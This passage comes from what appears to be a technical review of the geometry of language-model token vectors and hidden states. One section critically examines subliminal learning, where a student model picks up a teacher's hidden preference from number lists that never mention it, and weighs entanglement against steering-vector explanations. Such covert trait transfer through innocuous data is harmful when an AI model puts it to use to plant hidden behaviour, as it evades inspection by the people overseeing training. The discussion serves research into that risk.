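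Peng and colleagues found that the few top-ranked tokens were usually accurate, so the distortion has little effect on a program that always takes the most probable token. It has more effect on one that draws tokens at random or collects many different answers to the same question.

#### Checks on the result

The pattern held in all 12 groups when the researchers sampled five answers from each first token instead of always taking the most probable continuation. It also held for every letter except "W" and "X" when the task was to produce a word starting with a given letter, which requires no AI judge.

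In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, all 12 groups showed the effect, often more strongly. For food, tokens that shared a cluster with a top-10 token were right 48% of the time, compared with 81% for the others. In OLMo-7B, 10 of 12 groups showed the effect, but for landmarks and countries the difference was under one percentage point. A second run of the clustering on Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed it in 11 of 12 groups. For six categories, the paper lists the same group sizes, to two decimals, in the OLMo test and the second clustering run. The two checks used different models, so this is probably a copying error, and it makes both somewhat less reassuring.

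The comparison is also correlational. Single letters and short fragments may lead to wrong answers because they barely narrow down the word that follows, and they may rank high because many answers do begin with them. Neither effect would require their output vectors to be close together. Cluster size could also matter, because a token in a large cluster is more likely to share that cluster with a top-10 token by chance. Peng and colleagues chose K-means clustering on the grounds that it produces clusters of equal size, but the standard algorithm does not guarantee this.

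A token can also rank just behind the leader because it is frequent. Nielsen and colleagues found frequent tokens among the most likely in many contexts, but which tokens these are depends on the kind of text. When Pythia continued passages from a mixed web collection, the number of contexts in which a token ranked in the top ten correlated at 0.71 with its frequency in that collection, but only at 0.25 with its frequency in a collection of books. Because the output vectors are fixed, the hidden states must adapt to the kind of text to produce this shift.

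#### Reordering the list or changing the prompt

Peng and colleagues tried two remedies, and comparing them gives a rough idea of how much of the problem comes from the fixed vectors. The first leaves the hidden state unchanged and reorders the list, moving a token down for each higher-ranked token from its cluster. Over the first 50 tokens, the average share of correct answers rose from 76.3% to 77.1%.

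The second remedy changes the hidden state by adding the answers found so far to the prompt after every five tokens and asking the model for another. This makes the new hidden state less similar to the output vectors of the tokens already tried. The average share of correct answers rose to 83.3%, but the share for astronomical objects fell from 72.8% to 68.4%.

Rewording the request barely changed the hidden state and gave almost no improvement. Listing earlier answers helped more, but part of that gain may have come from the examples clarifying the request. The researchers tried to limit this effect by removing the examples before completing each answer, but the examples still influenced which first tokens came up. Correcting for the clusters alone recovered less than one percentage point, so either the reordering was too crude or the clusters account for only a small part of the errors.

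### What training one answer does to the others

Similarity between output vectors can also affect what a model learns. Suppose that a training step raises the probability of token a by adjusting only the hidden state. The step moves h in the direction

u_a − Σ p_s u_s,

where the sum is the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. For a step of size η, the logit of any token t then changes by

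η (u_t · u_a − u_t · Σ p_s u_s).

The first term is larger for tokens whose output vectors resemble that of a. If all vectors have length 1, it is 0.9η for a token whose vector has a cosine of 0.9 with a's, and zero for a token whose vector is perpendicular to a's, whether or not either token is a correct answer. The second term lowers the scores of tokens that resemble what the model already predicts, which can partly offset the gain for tokens similar to a.

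A real training step also changes the output vectors, though perhaps only slightly. Peng and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version trained further to follow instructions. The cosine between a token's old and new output vectors was typically above 0.99, and the similarities between different tokens also barely changed. The two models behave very differently, so most of that training must have worked by changing the hidden states.

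They then trained the model on single correct tokens from the top ten for their 60 requests, and measured how probabilities changed within the original top 100 after each step. On average, the total probability of tokens in the same cluster as the trained token rose by 0.98 percentage points, while that of correct tokens fell by 0.99. Teaching the model that "Panda" is a black and white animal would tend to raise the probability of "Q" more than that of the fragment that begins "Skunk".

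The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper does not make clear whether the cluster's total includes the trained token, whose probability should rise in any case. If it does, the token's neighbours gained less than 0.98 points and may even have lost probability. The other correct answers should lose some probability, because probabilities add up to 1 and the training example names only one answer. A cleaner test would leave the trained token out of both totals and compare correct and incorrect tokens at the same distance from it.

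The direction of the result does agree with the formula, which predicts that tokens with related output vectors gain probability together when the hidden state moves. A more disputed proposal extends this to "entangled tokens", whose meanings are unrelated but whose probabilities supposedly rise and fall together.

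## A disputed case: numbers that make a model favour an animal

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the same model on those lists. The second copy came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them.

One proposed explanation relies on the model's fixed token vectors. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training entangles "owl" with certain numbers, such as "087", so that anything that makes one more probable also makes the other more probable. Since owls have no obvious connection with 087, this would be an unusually clear case of the geometry of these vectors influencing an answer.

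### From "owl" to "087" and back

The argument starts from the softmax bottleneck, which means that some unrelated tokens must have overlapping output vectors. Zur and colleagues then explain the owl result in three steps:

1. Telling the first model (the teacher) to love owls raises the probability of "owl" in everything it writes, including lists of numbers.
2. This also raises the probability of the numbers entangled with "owl", so they appear more often in the lists.
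3. The second model (the student) learns to write those numbers more often, which raises its probability for "owl" too.

The scoring rule shows how overlapping vectors could do this. If the hidden state moves by s · u_owl, the logit of "087" changes by

s (u_087 · u_owl).

Moving the state by s · u_087 changes the logit of "owl" by the same amount. For the lists to contain a trace of owls, the logit of "087" must also rise more than those of other numbers, because an equal rise for all numbers would not affect which one the teacher writes.

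To find entangled numbers, the researchers told Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct to love owls and asked for its favourite animal. "Owl" was the most likely token, and they searched further down the ranking for the most probable number. Then, without training the model, they told it to love a number and asked for its favourite animal. When the number was "087", "owl" rose from a probability of 1% to become one of the five most likely tokens. The probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90% when the number was "23".

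The model favoured 12 of 18 animals when given their number, whereas training on number lists had worked for 7. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins, and neither worked for bulls, dogs or lions. Zur and colleagues take this overlap as a sign of a common cause, but it could also mean that some animals are easy to promote by any method.

They also found some support in the training data. For most animals, the entangled numbers appeared more often in that animal's lists than in the others. In a separate test on GPT-4.1 nano, they let the teacher write only tokens with a probability above 5%, and the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. That filter removes every improbable token, entangled or not, so the drop is weak evidence for entanglement in particular.

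### What the prompting result leaves open

The post bases its claim of shared geometry on these changes in behaviour. It reports no cosine similarity between an animal's output vector and a number's. The reversed test is poorly suited to detecting that similarity, because the model represents a "087" in the prompt with the token's input vector and uses the output vector only to score "087" as a possible next token.

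In an untied model such as Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the output vector of "087" with random numbers would therefore leave the logit of "owl" after "You love the number 087" exactly the same. Overlap between the output vectors of "087" and "owl" can still matter, but only if the prompt causes the layers to move the state in the direction of u_087 when the model is about to name an animal. The logit of "owl" would then rise because its own output vector points partly in that direction.

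The effect on "cat" seems too large for this to be the full explanation. Going from 1% to 90% multiplies the odds by 891, which requires the logit of "cat" to rise by about 6.8 relative to the other tokens. Suppose "23" is a single token, all output vectors have length 1, and the cosine between "cat" and "23" is 0.2, which is generous because very few pairs were that close in the models measured for *LLaCO*. If the state moves only along the vector of "23" and the other tokens' logits don't change, it must move 34 units to raise the logit of "cat" by 6.8. The logit of "23" then rises by 34. For "cat" still to finish at 90%, "23" must have started about six trillion times less likely than "cat".

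The layers more likely move the state toward "cat" in some other way. They may have learned a real association, because numbers and animals sometimes occur together in text. For example, snowy owls are on plate 121 of an 1827 book of American birds. Such an association wouldn't require the output vectors to overlap.

### How the models split numbers

The calculation for "cat" also wrongly assumed that Qwen-2.5 7B, the model that gave the result, has a token for "23". *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists the Qwen models among those that give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models have single tokens for all numbers of one to three digits. The token lists in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) also show that "10" is one token in Llama-3 and two in Qwen2.5-7B.

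| Model | Tokens in "23" | Tokens in "087" | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 3 | The "cat" and "owl" prompts; many of the training studies |
| Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B | 2 | 3 | Test of number length |
| Llama-3.1-8B and 70B | 1 | 1 | Direct test of output vectors |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 1 | Comparison before and after instruction training; logit-lens study |

So Qwen-2.5 7B has no output vector for "087" that could overlap with the one for "owl". The group's published code also uses Llama models, and the number may have come from one of those.

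Qwen's answers still change, but an explanation based on token-embedding similarity could use only the vectors for the ten digits. "23" and "32" contain the same two digits, as do many longer numbers. If "23" promotes cats and "32" does not, the difference must come from how the layers process the order of the digits. This would be easy to check by running both prompts.

### Measuring the vectors

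The direct test is in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026), which uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The problem of split numbers does not arise in these models because their vocabulary has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, including those that start with zero, for a total of 1,110 number tokens (10 + 100 + 1,000).

For each of 18 animals, Velmurugan computed the cosine between the animal's output vector and that of every number, then measured the animal's log-probability after telling the model to love each number. If shared output directions explain the effect, the cosines and log-probabilities should be positively correlated.

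They do, weakly. A separate comparison tested whether the link runs both ways. It correlated a number's score after the model is told to love the animal with the animal's score after the model is told to love the number.

| Correlation, averaged over 18 animals | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Output-vector cosine with the animal's score | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| The same, minus the average obtained with the other 17 animals' vectors | 0.155 | 0.046 |
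| Number's score after the animal with animal's score after the number | 0.109 | 0.085 |

A correlation of 0.188 corresponds to about 4% of the variation in an animal's score, and 0.108 to about 1%. The correlation fell by 0.080 between the two models (95% interval 0.035 to 0.127), and it fell for 14 of the 18 animals. It also fell by 0.065 on a set of 256 three-digit numbers, so mixing numbers of different lengths does not explain the decline.

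The second row of the table shows whether the match is specific to the animal. Some numbers might promote animals in general, so that the vector for "lion" would also predict the scores of "owl". This general effect accounts for little of the correlation in the 8B model but more than half of it in the 70B model, leaving very little that is specific to owls or lions.

Even the behavioural link is weak when measured across all the numbers. Numbers that become more probable when the model favours owls are only slightly better than other numbers at making it favour owls. The difference in the strength of this link between the 8B and 70B models is small enough to be due to chance.

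These averages could hide a few strong pairs. Zur and colleagues picked the top number for each animal, while Velmurugan correlated scores across all 1,110 numbers. An animal with only one effective number would therefore have a low correlation. Velmurugan also credits earlier work, including a workshop paper that Zur and colleagues wrote after their original study, with showing that the geometry of output vectors helps to identify effective numbers.

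Using cosine similarity may also affect the result. As the GPT-Neo example showed, adding one constant vector to every output vector changes the cosines but not the predictions, so a centred measure might correlate better. Two sizes of one model are also too few to establish a trend with scale.

An intervention on the output vectors would avoid these problems. In an untied model, one could remove the component of the "owl" output vector that lies along the "087" vector, leave every layer unchanged, and repeat the prompt. If "owl" still rose as much as before, the overlap would not be responsible. Velmurugan intervened on hidden states, and copying one from another number's prompt could transfer that number's effect, but Velmurugan did not change the output vectors.

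### A false association from number length

Testing entanglement in a Qwen model requires a score for a number that spans several tokens. The exact log-probability of a three-digit number is a sum:

S = ln p(first digit) + ln p(second digit | first) + ln p(third digit | first two).

Longer numbers tend to have lower summed log-probabilities, because each extra digit adds another negative term. Velmurugan found that dividing by the number of digits to correct for this creates a spurious association in the two small Qwen3 models.

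In an invented example with four numbers, each row gives a number's score when the model is made to favour an animal, and the animal's score when the model is made to favour that number.

| Digits in the number | Number's score, average per digit | Number's score, sum | Animal's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −6 | −5 |
| 1 | −5 | −5 | −6 |
| 3 | −4 | −12 | −3 |
| 3 | −3 | −9 | −4 |

Among numbers of the same length, a higher score for the number always goes with a lower score for the animal, a correlation of −1. Pooling all four numbers and using the average score per digit changes the correlation to +0.6. The three-digit numbers have higher averages, and the animal also happens to score higher after them, so the difference between the two lengths hides the pattern within each. With sums instead of averages, the pooled correlation is −0.98.

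The real data behaved in the same way, on a smaller scale:

| Correlation between the two scores | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit numbers only, sum | −0.050 | −0.048 |
| All lengths, sum | −0.098 | −0.162 |
| All lengths, average per digit | +0.097 | +0.233 |
| All lengths, average per digit, standardised within each length | −0.049 | −0.032 |

The +0.233 comes from the 110 numbers with one or two digits, whose scores differ as a group from those of the 1,000 three-digit numbers. Taken alone, it would look like better evidence of entanglement than anything in the Llama models. Long numbers have higher averages, plausibly because a second digit is no longer surprising once a model has written the first.

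This test compares behaviour in both directions and uses no vectors. It does not refute the result for "23" and "cat", which came from a larger Qwen model of an earlier generation. But it means that a positive correlation in any model that splits numbers into several tokens is weak evidence until someone checks it separately for numbers of each length.

### Similar vectors, different behaviour

Another way to test the role of output vectors is to compare two models whose output vectors are nearly the same. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-trained version. The entries of their output vectors correlate at 0.979.

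For each of 20 animals, they divided the animal's probability after "you love [number]" by its probability after an empty prompt, and kept the highest ratio among the numbers they tried. The ratio exceeded 1 for 18 animals in the instruction-trained model and for only one in the original model. In a larger set of 56 animals, the instruction-trained model's ratio exceeded 1 for 52. By a measure of absolute change, which they consider more reliable, the probability rose for 41.

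The difference between the two models must come largely from the layers, which respond to "you love" in one model and mostly do not in the other. The original model may not treat the sentence as an instruction. Chauhan and Shah conclude that the geometry is necessary but not sufficient. Their comparison supports only the claim that it is not sufficient, since they had no model without the geometry.

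The empty prompt is also a weak control. "You love" might make a model more likely to name an animal whatever number follows, and keeping the highest of many ratios raises the result. A better baseline would be the same sentence with other numbers.

An informal logit-lens study raised a different objection. For ten animals and the five numbers most entangled with each, it compared Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's hidden states with and without the instruction to love the animal. The animal's logit advantage grew through the layers with an average slope of 0.18, while the slope for the numbers was almost flat at 0.03. Based on this, the author suspects that the model does not process the numbers in connection with the animal at all.

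A flat line is weaker evidence than it looks. If the instruction moves the state only along the animal's output vector, and the vectors are equally long, a number with a cosine of 0.17 to that vector should have a slope 0.17 times as steep. That is 0.03. The result rules out strong coupling but is compatible with the weak coupling that small cosines would produce. (The lens is also unreliable in early layers, and the study assumed that numbers entangled in one size of Llama would be entangled in another.)

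The same study found that, in the published logits, telling the model to love peacocks raised the logits of all the numbers by about 9. For octopuses, even the most favoured number's logit fell by 0.06. Most of the change therefore depends on the animal and is common to all numbers, so it doesn't affect which number the model chooses. That choice depends on the small differences between numbers, and with more than a thousand numbers to compare, the one with the largest difference will always look special. These differences are probably not all noise, given the two-way correlation of 0.109 in Llama-3.1-8B, but they are much weaker evidence for entanglement than the raw logits suggest.

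### From prompting to training

Most of the results so far come from prompting a model without changing its weights, whereas the original finding was about training a student model. A number that makes a model favour an animal when it appears in a prompt may not do so when it appears in training data.

Training on numbers could make the student more likely to answer "owl", because raising the probability of one token also tends to raise the logits of tokens with similar output vectors, as the formula for a training step showed. But this happens at a position in a list of numbers, and the change must carry over to a question about animals for the student to answer "owl" later.

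*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) tested the training claim with controlled experiments and found that transfer does not need global token entanglement. "Global" presumably means that the link between tokens holds in every context. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the key result was that transfer persisted even when the student trained only on tokens that were not entangled.

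Transfer depended more on "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. After the same few digits, an owl-loving teacher might write 4 where a cat-loving one would write 7. When Schrodi and colleagues left these tokens out of the training objective, most of the transfer disappeared. The same digit can be a divergence token in one list and an ordinary one in another, so a table of similar vectors could not identify them. Cloud and colleagues had similarly found that moving numbers between a teacher's lists greatly weakened transfer, although the overall frequency of each number stayed the same.

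Blank and colleagues trace most of the effect to a single direction in the hidden states. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's states along this direction, and training gives the student a similar shift. When the researchers kept the instruction but removed this direction from the teacher's states while it wrote the lists, the student acquired almost no preference for the animal.

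The transfer can also weaken when the prompt changes. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B student on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The student named wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 20% when the system prompt said it was ChatGPT. The tokens' output vectors were identical in both cases and unchanged by training, because the training method, LoRA, added small trainable matrices only to the attention and perceptron layers.

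Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, the family in which Velmurugan measured the effect of prompts. That result would separate transfer from the prompt effect if it held up, but *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports a pattern of transfer in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and Zhong measured changes in log-probability, which can reveal shifts too small to alter the answer.

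Their main experiment gave each teacher one of 30 preferences, such as a favourite colour, and measured how each student's probabilities changed for all 30. Students often picked up a related preference. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The experimenters then tested which measurements taken before training predicted these changes. Across twelve settings of Qwen2.5-7B, three measures based on entangled tokens had correlations of −0.13 to 0.44 with the changes. A measure based on hidden states did better in every setting, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81. It takes the shift in hidden states that the teacher's instruction produces, adds it to an untrained student, and records which answers become more likely.

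Splitting numbers into several tokens may have lowered the scores of the entanglement measures. When Zhao and Zhong replaced two-digit numbers with randomly chosen single tokens, all three measures improved. For favourite cities, one rose from −0.11 to 0.44, still below the hidden-state measure's 0.72. In this study, entanglement means that telling the model it loves a token makes an answer more likely, so the results are evidence about the third step of the original argument and not directly about the cosines between vectors.

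Some evidence supports a role for output vectors in training. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, reports that editing a token's output vector can remove one kind of transfer. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) studied preferences for particular answer letters in Qwen2.5-7B and found that the geometry of entangled tokens predicted which letters would transfer most strongly. In the same study, leaving out divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its size, so both explanations can apply to the same model.

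Velmurugan compared the prompting measurements with published training results for 16 animals. The output-vector measure had a rank correlation of 0.56 with how well each preference transferred, which narrowly missed the significance threshold after correction for multiple tests. Steering the untrained model along the teacher's direction gave a correlation of 0.77. With only 16 animals and one training run for each, the gap between the two correlations could easily be chance. Repeated training runs on a model with single-token numbers would show whether output-vector similarity predicts anything about transfer that steering does not.

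## When close vectors lead to different predictions

In the owl experiments, the vectors of animals and numbers were mostly too dissimilar to explain a strong effect. Ambiguous words pose the opposite problem because the same vector can lead to different predictions. "Bank" has the same input vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about money, but a competent model will continue "They moored the boat by the river bank" differently from "She opened an account at the bank". The difference comes from the other words, which affect the prediction through the model's layers.

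That much follows from the transformer's design, but only an experiment can show how far the layers move the two uses apart and whether the distance between the resulting hidden states matches the difference between the predictions.

### Ambiguous words

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tracked ambiguous words through GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28) and Qwen2.5-32B (64). Some were homonyms, with unrelated meanings, like "bank". Others had gained a newer meaning from an older one, such as "mouse" for the computer device. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the sentences and the researchers edited them. After checks for each model, 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 pairs of the other kind remained. Both kinds gave similar results.

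At every layer, the researchers took the hidden states at the ambiguous word in the two sentences and computed their cosine distance, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. They also applied the logit lens to each state and compared the two sets of next-token probabilities, P and Q, by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P_t ln(P_t / Q_t).

This is zero when P and Q are the same. It is large when P favours tokens to which Q gives very little probability.

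The cosine distance rose from the early to the middle layers and then partly fell back, while the KL divergence kept rising. For homonyms in GPT-2, the KL divergence averaged 2.1 in the early layers, 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers.

The researchers used activation patching to test whether the late states still controlled the output. They swapped the ambiguous word's states between the two sentences, one layer at a time, and counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens matched those of the source sentence. The table gives the results for homonyms in early, middle and late layers. The distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models.

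| Model | Cosine distance (early, middle, late) | Top-ten match after the swap (early, middle, late) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 77–79%, 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 28–34%, 73–78%, 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 23–24%, 66–69%, 95% |

A late swap carried almost the whole prediction with it, even though the two states had moved closer together. But a figure near 95% is less striking than it looks. A model computes its next-token prediction from the final state at one position. If the researchers read the prediction at the swapped word, as the results suggest, a swap after the last layer would give 100% by construction, and a swap slightly earlier leaves few layers that could change the outcome. The middle-layer figures are more informative. (The early ones may reflect no effect at all, because the two sentences could share up to 40%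 of their top ten tokens before any swap.)

Another problem is that in some sentences, the context that identifies a word's meaning comes after the word. These models process text from left to right, so a word's hidden state cannot depend on what follows it. The pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" passed the checks for all three models, but the text up to "pen" is identical, so the two states at "pen" must be identical at every layer. Likewise, nothing before "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy" indicates a river. Some of the measured distance may therefore come from grammar or position rather than meaning.

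Scott and colleagues ran a control for this in Llama, using reordered sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In late layers, the distance between the two uses of a word such as "cat" was 0.19, compared with 0.48 for homonyms. However, the reordered sentences contain the same words, while most pairs of homonym sentences share few words. Using one meaning of "bank" in two unrelated sentences would be a fairer comparison.

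The KL figures should also be read with caution. The researchers kept only pairs whose predictions clearly differed, which guaranteed some divergence at the output. An average of 16.5 is also implausibly high for GPT-2, since it roughly means that the likely next token in one sentence has a probability of one in 14 million in the other. The paper does not mention a final normalisation in describing its lens. Without that step, hidden states that grow longer with depth would produce increasingly sharp probabilities, and the divergence would rise even if the angle between the states stayed the same.

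In Llama, setting a single layer's activations to zero reduced the cosine distance between uses of a word in later layers by only 4–14%, but it reduced the KL divergence between their predictions by 95–100%. In GPT-2 and Qwen, the two measures mostly decreased together.

### How close states can predict differently

Let h and h′ be the final hidden states for two sentences. The logit gap between answers a and b changes from one sentence to the other by

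(h − h′) · (u_a − u_b).

Only the part of h − h′ that lies along u_a − u_b changes the gap between a and b, however large the rest of the difference is. A small difference in that direction can reverse the prediction.

Suppose that "account" has the output vector (1, 0.5) and "erosion" has (1, −0.5). Then u_a − u_b = (0, 1), so the logit gap is simply the second number of the hidden state. Consider three states after the word "bank", leaving the final normalisation aside:

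| Hidden state | Logit gap | Odds | Cosine with the first state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 3) | 3 | 20 to 1 for "account" | 1 |
| (20, −3) | −3 | 20 to 1 for "erosion" | 0.96 |
| (2, 3) | 3 | 20 to 1 for "account" | 0.67 |

The state most similar to the first one gives the opposite answer, and the less similar one gives the same answer.

The closeness of the output vectors still limits how much the gap can change between two states, just as it limits the gap for a single state. The change cannot exceed |h − h′| |u_a − u_b|. In the example, the first two states are 6 apart and the output vectors are 1 apart, so the gap can change by at most 6, and it does change by 6.

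The late states in the homonym study were much too far apart for this limit to matter. GPT-2's late cosine distance of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of about 34 degrees. The model's states have 768 dimensions, and the final normalisation scales each one to a length of √768, or about 28, before applying its learned gains. Two states of that length at an angle of 34 degrees are about 16 apart. If the output vectors of two answers are 1 apart, the gap between their logits could change by as much as 16 from one state to the other.

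The states partly reconverged in the late layers but remained far apart. In Llama, the angle between them fell only from about 63 degrees in the middle layers to 59 in the late ones. For homonyms, the late distance was larger than the early one in GPT-2 and Qwen, and almost identical to it in Llama, which conflicts with Scott and colleagues' statement that predictions diverged most where the states were closest.

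### When distance begins to track prediction

Homonyms are a special case. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, asked more generally at which depth the distance between two hidden states starts to match the difference between the model's final predictions. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen 2.5 7B, with sets of 1,000 Wikipedia passages of either 15 tokens or 500–600 tokens. For every pair of passages in a set, they computed two distances at each layer:

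- the Euclidean distance, which is the ordinary length of the difference between two states;
- the angular distance, which ignores the states' lengths.

They then computed the rank correlation between each distance and the symmetric KL divergence between the two output distributions, which is the same whichever distribution comes first. A rank correlation of 1 means that a larger distance always goes with a larger divergence.

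Every passage ended with a full stop, so the input vector at that position was the same in all of them, and the raw embeddings were as uninformative as they are for "bank". Distances between the hidden states still reflected the differences between predictions, and both correlations rose gradually with depth.

At the fourth token from the end, where the passages have different tokens, angular distance was unrelated to the predictions in the early layers and became positively correlated with them about two thirds of the way through the layers. Euclidean distance was either negatively correlated with the predictions or uncorrelated. When the words of each passage were shuffled, angular distance did not correlate consistently with the predictions in either the early or the late layers.

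The lengths of the states explain the contrast, because

|x − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2|x||y| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between x and y. Two states that point the same way, with lengths of 10 and 30, are 20 apart. These three models use RMSNorm, which removes length before the scoring step, so as final states the two would give identical predictions. Haim and McNamee leave this step out of their own explanation and describe length as controlling how sharp the probabilities are. With the normalisation included, the length of the last state has no effect even on that.

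They also tested whether angles have a causal role, using 144 prompts of the form "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from January is". For each possible answer, they averaged the directions of the hidden states at the last token. They then turned one prompt's state toward the average direction for another answer without changing its length. In roughly the last third of the layers, this shifted the logits toward the new answer. Changing only the length had almost no effect at any layer. The experiment compared only the logits of the twelve months, and the models answered 70–95% of the prompts correctly, so it is only a narrow test of whether angles have a causal role in general.

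This study's early-layer results are the closest to a test of raw embeddings, because a token's state in those layers still consists largely of its input vector. There, the angle between two different tokens' states did not indicate how similar the predictions would be. The correlations in later layers concern only what the layers have computed.

Even at the very end, distance is an incomplete guide. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared the final hidden states of 1,024 web passages in six models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The correlation between cosine distance and the KL divergence of the outputs ranged from 0.25 in Mistral-7B to 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which corresponds to 6–40% of the variation. A final hidden state fully determines the model's prediction, so the rest of the variation was not missing from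 the states. A single distance weights every direction equally, whereas the scoring step weights directions according to the output vectors. (The figure is also a linear correlation, which would understate a curved relationship.)

The same study shows that a passage's state can approach its own final state long before that final state is the nearest one. From the first measured layer, a passage's state was on average closer to its own final state than to those of other passages. But many individual final states of other passages were closer still. In five of the six models, hundreds were closer by Euclidean distance over much of the network's depth.

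A simplified model from the paper explains how both can be true. Suppose the other 1,023 final states point in random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions, and let c be the cosine between the current state and its own final state. The expected number of competitors is about

1,023 × (1 − Φ(c√2000)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With c = 0.01, about 335 competitors remain. With c = 0.05, there are 13, and with c = 0.1, practically none. A small, steady change in angle can therefore make a state specific quite suddenly. Real final states do not point in random directions, and this version fitted the data worst in five of the six models, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism only.

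Mudarisov and colleagues also prove that a state moving in a straight line toward its final value can lose competitors but never gain any. Measured by cosine distance, new competitors kept appearing even as the total fell, so the real states do not take the straight path. This is another reason closeness at one layer is a poor basis for predicting the outcome.

### Decision regions

The scoring rule divides the space of final hidden states into regions, one for each token that can rank first. The output vectors determine the boundaries between these regions. Two states can be close together but on opposite sides of a boundary, as (20, 3) and (20, −3) are, so a different token ranks first for each.

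In *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, Brett (2026) measured how close a model's states lie to the boundaries between tokens, using the margin, which is the highest logit minus the second highest. Dividing the margin by |u_a − u_b|, where u_a and u_b are the output vectors of the top two tokens, gives the distance to the boundary between them. For a given margin, the state is therefore farther from the boundary when the two vectors are more similar. If the margin is 1 and both vectors have length 1, the distance is 0.7 when the vectors are perpendicular and 2.2 when their cosine is 0.9.

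The model was Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which has 32 layers and uses the same token vectors for input and output. Across 256,577 positions in Wikipedia text, the median margin between the top two logits was 1.03, and 30% of margins were below 0.5. At a margin of 0.5, the top token is only 1.6 times as likely as the runner-up, so a small change in the hidden state could reverse their order. The top token was correct 22% of the time when the margin was below 0.5 and 99% of the time when it was above 5.

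Brett then applied the final scoring step to the state after each layer and computed a penalty that is high when the leading tokens are hard to separate. This measure of geometric ambiguity correlated across positions with the model's final error, the surprisal of the actual next token.

| Layers | Rank correlation between ambiguity and final error |
|---|---|
| 4–20 | None |
| 24–28 | −0.29 |
| 31–32 | 0.84 |

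The negative value means that the positions where the model would eventually do well tended to look more ambiguous in layers 24 to 28. Brett suggests that the last layers sharpen these states into clear decisions. The lens's known faults could also explain the result, since a wide margin in an intermediate layer could be an error in the lens's reading. Brett warns against treating these readings as the layer's own classification.

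Much of the 0.84 correlation follows from the definitions, because both quantities are computed from the same logits at the last layer. If the margin is m, the top token's probability is at most 1/(1 + exp(−m)), which is 62% for a margin of 0.5. A narrow margin therefore guarantees some error even when the top token is right. The rest of the correlation arises because this model tends to be correct when it is confident.

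The output vectors were the same at every layer, so the change from −0.29 to 0.84 must come from the hidden states. The result comes from a single-author preprint that tested one model, and the exact layers may differ in other models.

### How long the input token stays readable

The layers do not completely discard the input token, so raw input vectors could still influence later distances. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe for each layer of several models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The probe maps a hidden state h to Wh + b and picks the token whose input vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Its accuracy shows how well a linear map can recover the token the model read at that position.

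Accuracy started high in the earliest layers, dropped to its lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the output. Token identity therefore does not fade steadily as meaning replaces it. Even when a token is readable, it does not necessarily influence the prediction.

Wording also continued to affect distances. Rizwan and colleagues compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that shared most of its words but had a different meaning. In a substantial share of cases, the paraphrase was no closer to the original than the other sentence was, and on the harder of their two test sets this remained common even in the upper layers. So two hidden states can be close because the prompts share words, regardless of what the model predicts.

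The final states also retain information about the current token. Mudarisov and colleagues took a passage's first-layer state and measured how often another passage's final state was closer to it than the passage's own final state was. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this was true of 36% of final states from passages that ended in the same token and 6% from passages that ended in a different one. The passage's own final state was still usually closer in both groups, which means that the first-layer state had also begun to reflect the wider context.

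Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, took a 12-layer BERT model trained to classify film reviews and replaced single tokens with their nearest neighbours among the input embeddings. Across 500 reviews, they tracked the replacements that changed the input least, most of them for punctuation marks or numbers. The distance between the original and altered hidden states grew with depth, except at the last layer. The distance was Euclidean, so some of this growth could reflect longer hidden-state vectors.

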